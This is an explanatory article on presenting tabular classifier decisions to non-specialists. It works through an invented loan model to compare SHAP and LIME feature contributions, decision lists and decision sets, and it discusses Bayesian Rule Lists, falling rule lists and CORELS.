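# Explaining a classifier to non-specialists: feature contributions, decision lists and decision sets

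## One loan decision explained in three formats

A classifier is a computer model that puts each case into one of a fixed number of classes. A tabular classifier does this for cases stored as rows of a table, where each column holds a named feature such as income, blood pressure or months in the current job. Tables are among the most common forms of data in industry and science, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) includes credit histories and patient records among its examples. A lender's classifier takes a credit history and returns "approve" or "refuse", while a hospital's takes a patient record and returns a diagnosis or a level of risk.

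Hardly anyone can read the most accurate of these models directly. For two decades, the most accurate were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Qu and colleagues report that pretrained neural networks now rank well ahead of them, and the largest network in the family they developed has 214 million parameters. A person who wants to know why such a model refused a loan needs a separate explanation, and researchers have developed several formats for it.

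The non-specialist reader may be the applicant, a patient, or a caseworker who handles files that a model has already sorted. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan and offer a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Such readers may have less time for an explanation than a data scientist has, and they can understand it only as far as they understand the features it names, as Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*.

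### The loan model and applicant A

An invented lender uses a model with three yes/no features: whether the applicant has debt above 40% of income, missed a payment in the last year, and has been in the job for less than a year. The model rejects an application when debt is above 40% of income and at least one of the other two features is true. Real refusal notices use similar terms. The sample notice in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, has boxes for "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income".

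Three yes/no features make eight possible combinations, and the model refuses three of them. If all eight are equally common, the average refusal rate is 3/8, or 0.375.

Applicant A has high debt, a missed payment and a settled job. The model refuses. One way to explain this is to list A's features with a number for each:

| Applicant A's feature | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|
| Debt above 40% of income | +0.42 |
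| Missed payment in the last year | +0.29 |
| Settled job (a year or more) | −0.08 |

Each row is a feature-contribution pair, which gives a feature of the case and a signed number for how far it moved the model's output. The contributions (exactly 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12) sum to 0.625. Adding them to the average refusal rate of 0.375 gives 1, the output for "refuse". They come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders of revealing the features.

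*CoAX* (2026), a study of how people read such explanations, distinguishes signed attribution from plain feature importance, which keeps the supporting scores and sets the opposing ones to zero. Plain importance would show A's settled job as zero, so A would not learn that it counted in favour of approval. Contributions can also be explained without numbers. Rossberg and colleagues turn SHAP values into sentences, with the supporting features first and the opposing ones as a caveat, so A might read "refused because debt is high and a payment was missed, although the job is settled".

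The same model can also take the form of a decision list, a series of if-then rules joined by "else":

1. If debt is not high, approve.
2. Else if there is a missed payment, refuse.
3. Else if the job is new, refuse.
4. Else approve.

The reader starts at the top and follows the first rule that applies. A's debt is high, so rule 1 does not apply. A has a missed payment, so rule 2 applies, the loan is refused, and the reader can stop. Rivest (1987), who introduced the form in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined it as a sequence of condition-value pairs in which the last condition is always true, so some rule always applies. However, each rule has to be read together with the ones before it. Rule 2 on its own seems to refuse everyone with a missed payment, but an applicant with a missed payment and low debt gets the loan under rule 1.

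A decision set does without the order:

- If debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse.
- If debt is high and the job is new, refuse.
- Default: approve.

A meets the conditions of the first rule, which holds regardless of the rules above or below it. The last line gives the default label, the class assigned when no rule applies. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), who make the case for this format in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, let the model builder choose the default. In their own experiments, they used the most common class in the training data.

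Decision sets also need a tie-break, a procedure that picks a class when rules for different classes apply to the same case. The loan set doesn't need one because both of its rules lead to refusal. If the lender added a third rule, "if the job is settled, approve", A would match one rule for approval and one for refusal, and the printed rules alone would not decide the case. Lakkaraju and colleagues choose the rule that scored best on the training data, and mention a majority vote as another possibility.

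### One decision or all of them

The table of contributions is a local explanation. It accounts only for A's refusal, and an applicant with different features would get different numbers. The list and the set are global explanations, since either one gives the model's answer for every possible applicant. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their example of a case that calls for local explanation. They suggest that global explanations may matter more to someone looking for bias or scientific understanding.

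The same format can give a local or a global explanation, though. In *Rules or Weights*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed people a global version of the contribution format. Each feature has one factor, the same for all cases, which the reader multiplies by the feature's value in a given case. A single rule taken out of its set and shown to A is a local explanation.

Coverage and precision measure how good such a single rule is. Coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those cases in which the model gives the rule's answer. "If there is a missed payment, refuse" applies to four of the eight combinations, and the model refuses two of those four, so the rule's coverage and precision are both 50%. Adding high debt as a second condition lowers coverage to 25% and raises precision to 100%. A local rule of this sort is called an anchor, meaning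 that when it applies, the model almost always gives the rule's answer, whatever the other features are. For example, the model would still refuse A if A lost the settled job.

The job makes no difference to A's outcome, but it still has a contribution of −0.08 in the table because SHAP averages over the different orders in which features can be added. In the orders where the job comes before the payment record, a settled job lowers the chance of refusal. The anchor and the table are both correct, but they describe different aspects of the model.

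### Rules that are the model and rules that imitate it

So far the list and the set have been the model itself. The lender could make every decision from either one, and A would be reading the actual procedure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should normally work this way. One of her examples is a three-rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary model that is widely used in the US justice system and requires more than 130 factors.

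Rules can also describe a model that works in a different way. They are then a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown to readers in its place. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the global version of the task as finding a readable predictor that mimics the black box. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) adds the local version, which copies the complex model only near one case, where a simple model has a better chance of matching it. A rule model and a rule surrogate can look identical, so A cannot tell from the wording whether "If debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse" is the rule that refused A or an approximation of what a large network did.

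The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the model. Suppose the lender keeps its model secret and publishes a one-line surrogate that refuses applicants with high debt and approves everyone else. The surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight combinations, a fidelity of 87.5%, and differs only for people with high debt, a clean payment record and a settled job. A's case counts towards that fidelity because both give the same answer. But A would think that debt alone decided the matter, and would never learn that the loan would have been approved without the missed payment.

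Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, is therefore a stricter demand than fidelity. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can never be fully faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and readers cannot know whether theirs is one of them. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly can mislead. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in her datasets. A surrogate that included race might match the model's predictions well, but a defendant who read it would wrongly believe that the model used race.

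Lundberg and Lee agree with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They argue for surrogates because the most accurate models on large datasets are often complex and need a simpler stand-in to explain them. Rudin replies that on tables with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between complex and simple models is often insignificant. She wrote before the pretrained networks arrived, and the rankings that Qu and colleagues report compare those networks with boosted trees and other deep networks. The rankings don't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by switching to a short list of rules, so the lender would have to measure that on its own data.

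Rules that copy a complex model closely can also be too numerous to read. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025), in *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, wrote out every path through a forest of 100 decision trees that classified the movements of fishing vessels, and got 9,939 distinct rules. Anyone who explains a complex model therefore has to give up some faithfulness for readability, or the reverse.

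How much a person can read depends partly on what they already know. A cognitive chunk is a combination of conditions that a reader can hold in mind as one unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a reader's experience to determine which chunks the reader has. A loan officer may see "high debt and a missed payment" as one familiar type of borrower, while A has to keep track of two separate conditions.

All three formats describe the model correctly in the loan example, but this is not typical. *XALIGN* (2026) compares attribution methods with rules on the German Credit data, a table of applicants labelled as good or bad risks. All three attribution methods agreed on the direction of one feature's effect, but the rules gave the opposite direction. An applicant given only one format would not have known about the conflict.

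### Two tests of whether a reader has understood

Asking readers whether an explanation is clear shows only whether they feel they understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests with right and wrong answers. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and a case and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a counterfactual task, the person also sees the model's answer and says what would have to change in the case to get a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses a second form of this task, in which the experimenter changes the case and the person predicts the model's answer for the altered case.

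A reader doing forward simulation might have to predict the decision for a new applicant with high debt, no missed payment and a new job. Rule 3 of the decision list gives "refuse", as does the second rule of the decision set. A's table of contributions helps little, because it has no number for a clean payment record or for a new job. The comparison is hardly fair, since the table covers only A, and an experiment that compares a local explanation with a global one partly measures this difference in scope.

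In the counterfactual task, the reader works out what would have got A the loan. Either lower debt or a clean payment record would have been enough. The decision set shows this clearly, because A meets one rule, that rule has two conditions, and the default is to approve if either condition fails. The table is easy to misread. Subtracting the 0.42 for debt from 1 leaves 0.58, and subtracting the 0.29 for the missed payment instead leaves 0.71. A reader who treats anything above one half as a refusal would wrongly conclude that neither change would have been enough.

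A wrong answer on either test doesn't by itself show whether the reader misunderstood a good explanation or correctly followed a bad one. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) therefore treats both tests as evidence about faithfulness and intelligibility together.

Researchers who have compared the formats disagree about which one to give lay readers. Some favour feature contributions, which work with almost any model and show which features mattered most. Others prefer ordered rules, because a reader can start at the top and stop at the first match. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that unordered rules serve readers better, since each can be understood without the rest. Rawshan and colleagues found no format that was best in every case, either in earlier experiments or in their own, and conclude that the best choice depends on the data and the task.

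## The case for feature contributions

With feature contributions, a lender or hospital can keep a model nobody can read and still explain its predictions. The contributions can be calculated from the model's answers alone. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME that works this way. Because LIME works with any classifier, a lender can change its model and keep the same kind of explanation, or compare two candidate models side by side. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

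Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose model has predicted flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare both with what she knows about the patient. A rule such as "if sneezing and headache, then flu" would leave out the fatigue, because the rule doesn't need it. A contribution list can include every feature, even those that count against the prediction. If the list is too long, it can be sorted by size of contribution and cut to the top few rows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that lay readers "may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features" than with the diagrams that specialists use.

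They also tested lay readers, recruited online, on two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first scored 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on fresh web pages, because it had learned from details such as header words. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Shown at most six weighted words per document, participants were good at picking the second classifier, although the ordinary test scores favoured the first. This is evidence that non-specialists can use such lists. It may not carry over to credit decisions, because few applicants could say whether a credit feature deserves its weight, whereas anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

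### Models that are already a list of contributions

Some models make predictions by adding up feature contributions, so a list of those contributions fully explains the prediction. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) opens with the example of CHADS2, a score doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, a sum the patient can check, and the printed table converts this to a risk of 8.5%.

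A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2. Ustun and Rudin instead learn points from data, restrict them to small whole numbers, and convert the total s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). Newer methods make the tables shorter. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) describes a method that needed on average 60% fewer rules for classification than AutoScore, an existing regression-based tool.

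The invented lender's model also fits this form. An applicant gets 2 points for high debt, 1 for a missed payment and 1 for a new job, and is refused at 3 or more. This scoring reproduces the model's answer for all eight combinations. Applicant A has 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, and can see that either lower debt or a clean payment record would have brought the total below 3.

Points are crude for a feature such as income, where the effect may rise, level off and fall. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead:

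g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve for one feature. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which the parts can be added. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine in *InterpretML*. It learns the curves by training on one feature at a time in rotation. To make a prediction, it looks up each feature's value on its curve and adds the results, so the contributions for one person come directly from the model.

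The accuracy of these models supports the case. On a standard income dataset, Nori and colleagues measured how well models ranked people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their model scored 0.928, the same as a leading boosted-tree program, while logistic regression scored 0.907. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine led slightly, and most of the others, including decision trees, were hard to tell apart. So a lender that wants a readable model gives up little or no accuracy by choosing an additive one over a tree. The comparison left out black-box models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the lender would lose by not using one.

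Additive models can still be hard to read. Nori and colleagues add terms for pairs of features to gain accuracy, but each pair term produces a row that belongs to two features. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces these models learn for pairs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. John (2025) notes in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the curves are not always unique. For example, raising the whole income curve by 0.5 and lowering the debt curve by 0.5 changes two rows of everyone's list but leaves every prediction the same. Developers therefore need a convention, such as centring each curve on zero, to make the rows meaningful.

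### LIME: a linear formula that holds near one case

When the model isn't additive, LIME fits a small additive model as a local surrogate. To explain A's refusal, it invents applicants by altering some of A's features and runs the lender's model on each of them. It then fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to the invented applicants who most resemble A. The coefficients of the formula are the contributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

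L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained, L is the error of g as an imitation of f, π is the closeness weighting and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For a linear g, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case to be explained, z is an invented case, and z′ records which of the original features z keeps. D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight given to z falls with that distance. The penalty rules out any formula with more than K features. A first regression picks the K features, and a second sets their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the reader can handle.

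The loan model is small enough to work through by hand, using all eight combinations instead of a random sample. If each altered feature halves a case's weight, the best-fitting formula starts at −0.15 and adds 0.78 for high debt, 0.44 for the missed payment and −0.22 for the settled job. The total is 0.85, while the model's output for A is 1, so the formula only approximates the decision. If K were two, the formula would leave out the settled job.

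The weights also depend on σ. As the neighbourhood narrows, the weights for debt and the missed payment both approach 1 and the weight for the job approaches 0. This makes sense, because only a change in debt or payment record would reverse A's refusal. A wider neighbourhood brings in applicants less like A and gives the job some influence. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers chose such settings by rule of thumb.

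### Shapley values and applicant A

Lundberg and Lee's alternative, SHAP, takes its formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had used it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

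The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when i becomes known. The formula therefore averages this change over all orders, and three features have only six orders.

When nothing is known about A, the average refusal rate is 3/8. Once the high debt is known, four combinations remain and the model refuses three of them, so the rate rises to 3/4. The missed payment then raises it to 1, and the settled job leaves it there. The first row below shows this order:

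| Order of revealing A's features | Refusal rate at each step | High debt | Missed payment | Settled job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, payment, job | 3/8, 3/4, 1, 1 | +3/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Debt, job, payment | 3/8, 3/4, 1/2, 1 | +3/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Payment, debt, job | 3/8, 1/2, 1, 1 | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Payment, job, debt | 3/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Job, debt, payment | 3/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
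| Job, payment, debt | 3/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | | **+5/12** | **+7/24** | **−1/12** |

The averages are the contributions in A's original table. They make up exactly the difference between 3/8 and 1 because every order starts and ends there:

3/8 + 5/12 + 7/24 − 1/12 = 1

In general, the contributions sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and LIME's 0.85 fails it. They also require that a feature missing from the case get zero, and that a feature's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, which is the main theoretical argument for SHAP. But the proof takes v as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that different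 ways of averaging over the unknown features give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, as they are in A's example.

The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature and passes a million at 20, so software usually has to take shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee found that a regression like LIME's gives exact Shapley values if it uses particular weights. These include infinite weights on the case where no features are known and the case where all of them are, which force the contributions to add up to the correct total.

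A contribution also depends on its starting point. In the points version of the loan model, A's settled job earns 0 and looks neutral. For a linear score with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A's points of 2, 1 and 0 then become +1, +0.5 and −0.5, counted from an average score of 2. The total is still 3, but the settled job now counts in A's favour, because half of all applicants have a new job. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) similarly proves that in naive Bayes, a simple probability model, the model's own contributions differ from its Shapley values by a shift that is the same for everyone. A lender should tell readers whether it measures from zero or from the average applicant.

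Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. They told 52 people about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right and earned $5. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men could each have earned $4 alone and the first added one more. In this test and another with 30 people, participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This suggests that SHAP's way of sharing credit seems fair to people. But the participants knew exactly how the payment worked, while an applicant reading the finished numbers has to infer how a model they have never seen works.

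### Log-odds and the lay reader

A's contributions are in units of probability, but many real displays use log-odds. The odds of refusal are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of refusal means odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1, and an even chance means log-odds of 0. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a common chart of contributions, SHAP explains classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, in log-odds by default.

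Boosted trees, logistic regression and additive classifiers all add contributions in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. In log-odds, a term in an additive model adds the same amount whatever the other features are. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, that same amount changes the probability less for someone who is already near 0 or 1.

*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems* includes a points table for bank customers in which one point can change the probability by very different amounts. Going from a total of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 22.5% to 44.2%, while going from −4 to −3 raises it only from 0.5% to 1.4%. In both cases the log-odds rise by about 1. A reader who sees "+1.0" beside a feature can't tell how much it changes the probability without knowing the starting point.

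The choice of scale can change which features seem to matter most. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the same model's important features ranked differently in log-odds than in probability. It describes log-odds as natural for the model and probability as often more useful for communicating findings.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, defend log-odds for human readers too. They express each feature's contribution as its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight is log 2, whatever the odds were before. Adding the weights to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. They cite psychological research finding that people's stated confidence followed log-odds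 and that people were less biased when they answered in log-odds.

Their own user study is less encouraging. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and gave them a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Most then used the tool successfully to answer questions, but seven struggled with the starting probabilities. Some confused negative evidence with a negative value of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result. An applicant gets no tutorial and is likely to do worse. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants were misled by signs in another way, treating a contribution's sign and size as evidence of which way to change the feature.

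Lenders can avoid part of the problem by showing probabilities, as the points tables do. CHADS2 and the bank table list a probability beside every possible total, so readers add small whole numbers and don't have to work with logarithms. A chart of SHAP values could at least show the starting and final probabilities.

### Adding up cues

Supporters can also draw on older research into human judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed studies that compared experts' intuition with formulas that add up weighted cues, for instance to predict students' grades. Formulas with the best possible weights beat intuition. Dawes showed that formulas with worse weights did too, and that giving every cue the same weight worked well.

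*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells an example in which Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by comparing how often they had sex with how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse. The samples are tiny, but the formula uses only two cues and anyone can apply it.

Suppose we give A's warning signs (high debt, missed payment, new job) equal weight and refuse anyone with two or more. This rule agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight combinations, and differs only for an applicant with low debt, a missed payment and a new job. If equal weights do this well, readers may get most of the benefit from knowing which features counted and in which direction, without the exact weights.

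However, Dawes's evidence is about the accuracy of formulas, and the people in those comparisons did worse than the formulas when they combined the cues in their heads. The evidence supports giving readers a sum to work out, as a points table does. It doesn't show that they will correctly add up a list of contributions by eye, which would need separate experiments.

Research in the same field also supports rules. Rawshan and colleagues point to later studies in which short, explicit rules rivalled regression when time or information was limited. The best-known of these rules is Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's "take the best", in which a person choosing between two options checks the most informative cue first and stops as soon as one cue separates them. Someone who has all the facts and time to add them up, such as A reading a refusal letter at home, can use a full list of contributions.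 A caseworker with a queue of files works in conditions closer to those in which short rules did well.

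## The case for decision lists

A caseworker can apply the loan list quickly. Four of the eight combinations stop at rule 1 because debt is low, two stop at rule 2, and the last two need a third check. If all eight are equally common, the caseworker answers an average of 1.75 yes/no questions per applicant and does no arithmetic.

In a decision list, exactly one rule decides each case, so the lender doesn't need a way to resolve conflicts between rules. Someone reading one applicant's file can stop at the first rule that matches. The list can also be the model itself rather than an explanation of another model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

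### What a list can express

Rivest defined a k-decision list as one in which each rule joins at most k yes/no conditions with "and". The loan list is a 1-decision list, since each rule tests one feature. The decision set for the same model needs two conditions in each rule, so here ordering the rules lets each one use fewer conditions.

Rivest proved that this advantage is general. If unordered rules have at most k conditions each and all give the same answer, with the opposite answer as the default, then listing them in any order above the default produces a k-decision list. A decision tree, where each answer leads to a different next question, also converts to a k-decision list if no path has more than k questions. k-decision lists can express more than either because they can mix answers, so an early rule can make an exception to a broader one below it. Rivest describes a list as a general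 pattern with exceptions.

One step in Rivest's proof was wrong. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) gave a counterexample to that step, then proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

### Learning a list one rule at a time

Rivest also showed how to learn a list from examples. The learner finds a condition for which all matching examples have the same answer, makes it the next rule, removes those examples and repeats. On the eight loan combinations, "debt is not high" is the only single condition that works at the start, because the model approves all four applicants without high debt. Among the other four, "missed payment" covers two refusals. "New job" then covers one more refusal, and the last applicant is approved.

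This greedy method never gets stuck if some list fits all the examples, because that list also fits whatever examples remain. Rivest then used a known theorem to show that the learned list will probably work on new cases. If N lists are possible, a list that fits

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

random examples has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With C possible conditions, N is at most 3^C × C!, since each condition can be absent, paired with one answer or paired with the other, and the order is free. For 20 yes/no features and one condition per rule, about 3,200 examples give 95% confidence that the error is at most 5%.

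Researchers still build on this method. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (2026) adds privacy protection for the people in the training data while keeping essentially the same guarantees. Its algorithm picks each rule partly at random, favouring rules with few errors, so that the finished list reveals little about any one person's record.

Rivest's guarantee depends on some list fitting the data perfectly. In real lending records, two applicants can have identical features even though only one repays, so no list is right about both. Rivest left such noisy data as an open problem. He also pointed out that finding the shortest list that fits is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. A list that fits can be useless to a reader, since a learner could turn every example into its own rule. Later methods therefore accept some errors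 to keep the list short.

### Bayesian Rule Lists and the risk of stroke

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, set out to replace CHADS2, a points score for stroke risk, with a decision list of similar length. They had records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis.

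Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, starts by collecting candidate conditions. They kept every single condition or pair of conditions that held for at least 10% of patients, which gave them about 2,200 candidates. They then gave each possible list a prior probability, meaning its probability before the outcomes are taken into account. The prior favours short lists with few conditions per rule, and the user sets the expected numbers, in this case three rules with one condition each. By Bayes' rule,

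p(list | outcomes) ∝ p(outcomes | list) × p(list)

so a longer list has to predict the outcomes well enough to make up for its lower prior. There are far too many lists to score them all. The program therefore takes a random list and repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule, in such a way that it visits probable lists more often. From the lists it has visited, it returns the most probable one of about average length. One run gave this list:

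| Rule | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Else if cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Else if an earlier mini-stroke | 23.8% |
| Else if a narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Else if 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Else | 8.7% |

The 78-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke, who scored 4 points on CHADS2, stops at the second line of the list unless she is paralysed on one side. Her diabetes doesn't affect the estimate. The list gives her a risk of 47.8%, compared with 8.5% in the CHADS2 table, but the two figures come from different groups of patients, so comparing them doesn't show which is right for her.

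The lists scored 0.756 on a ranking scale where 1 is perfect, and CHADS2 scored 0.721. A newer version of CHADS2 with three more risk factors scored 0.677. This is good evidence that a short list can beat a score doctors use, but weaker evidence that lists are better than point scores. The lists came from the same database as the test patients and could draw on more than 4,000 features, while CHADS2 has five fixed ones. Logistic regression, which adds up contributions, had the same data as the lists and scored 0.767. Random forests, which are too complex to read, scored 0.774.

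The lists clearly beat two greedy tree-building programs, which both scored 0.704. Letham and colleagues also tested their method on finished noughts and crosses boards, where a player can win in eight ways. It found all eight and classified every board correctly, while the greedy programs got 94% and 90% right.

### Falling rule lists

The risks in the stroke list mostly fall from top to bottom, but they rise slightly at the fifth line and again at the last. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) describe a model in which the risk never rises from one line to the next, because the odds on each line equal the odds on the line below multiplied by a factor of at least 1. A doctor who needs to find only the most urgent patients can then read the top few rules and stop.

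Wang and Rudin used data on about 8,000 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Patients with bed sores who had skipped appointments are at the top of their list, with a risk of 33%. The 3,031 patients who match none of the rules are at the bottom, with a risk of 0.9%. The lists ranked patients about as well as the alternatives, scoring 0.80 against 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for random forests. The gap was larger on a public dataset of spam emails, where the list scored 0.91 and both of the others scored 0.97.

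A falling list is also easier to use out of order, because a patient who matches several rules always gets the highest risk among them. A doctor could check the rules in any order and take the largest figure. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen, 2017) sped up learning by discarding partial lists that could not lead to a better result.

### CORELS and the prediction of re-arrest

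None of these methods can tell a lender whether a better list exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that can. It gives each list a score, where lower is better:

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

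CORELS builds lists from the top and relies on the fact that later rules can't undo earlier mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 10% of cases, for a score of 0.13. A two-rule partial list that already misclassifies 12% will score at least 0.14 however it continues, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules. It also discards any rule that decides too few cases, and keeps only the best ordering of the same rules. Once it has examined or ruled out every possible list, the best one found is certain to be optimal.

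Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. From 122 candidate conditions, one can make about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules. CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that nothing beat it. The most common result was:

1. If aged 18–20 and male, predict re-arrest.
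2. Else if aged 21–22 with two or three past crimes, predict re-arrest.
3. Else if more than three past crimes, predict re-arrest.
4. Else predict no re-arrest.

The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on people left out of the training data, and COMPAS, the commercial score, was right 66.0% of the time. That difference is too small to favor either one, because results varied by nearly two percentage points between test groups. None of eight other methods, including random forests, did better by a statistically significant margin. A list that anyone can apply in seconds was therefore about as accurate here as the alternatives, although all of these models were wrong about a third of the time.

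The lists were readable but still unfair. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted re-arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the lists at least show a possible reason, because Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records.

The certificate covers only lists made from the chosen candidates, scored on the training data with the chosen λ. A different kind of model could still be more accurate.

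The re-arrest list is also poor evidence for ordered rules in particular. Its first three rules all give the same answer, so their order makes no difference, and Angelino and colleagues note that such lists can be rewritten as unordered rules. Order does matter in one of their lists for New York police stops, which predicts whether officers will find a weapon. One rule predicts "no" for stops on housing authority property, and the next predicts "yes" for stops in Manhattan. A stop on housing authority property in Manhattan can match both, and because the "no" rule comes first, it acts as an exception to the "yes" rule.

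### Choosing among near-optimal lists

CORELS slows down as the number of candidates grows. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025) uses a neural network to propose fewer of them. On one dataset, this cut the number of candidates from 275,003 to 1,409. CORELS ran about 240 times faster, and its accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.3%. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) saves time by learning from a random sample of the records, with a guarantee that the list is close to optimal.

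*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that keep lists short by minimising the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. That total is a closer measure of the reader's work, since a rule with two conditions can take two checks.

Exact search may not always be worth the effort. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) cites research on decision trees in which greedy methods were often optimal or nearly so. That conflicts with the stroke and noughts-and-crosses results, so the benefit of exact search seems to depend on the data. A lender that uses a greedy method won't know how far its result is from optimal unless it also runs an exact one.

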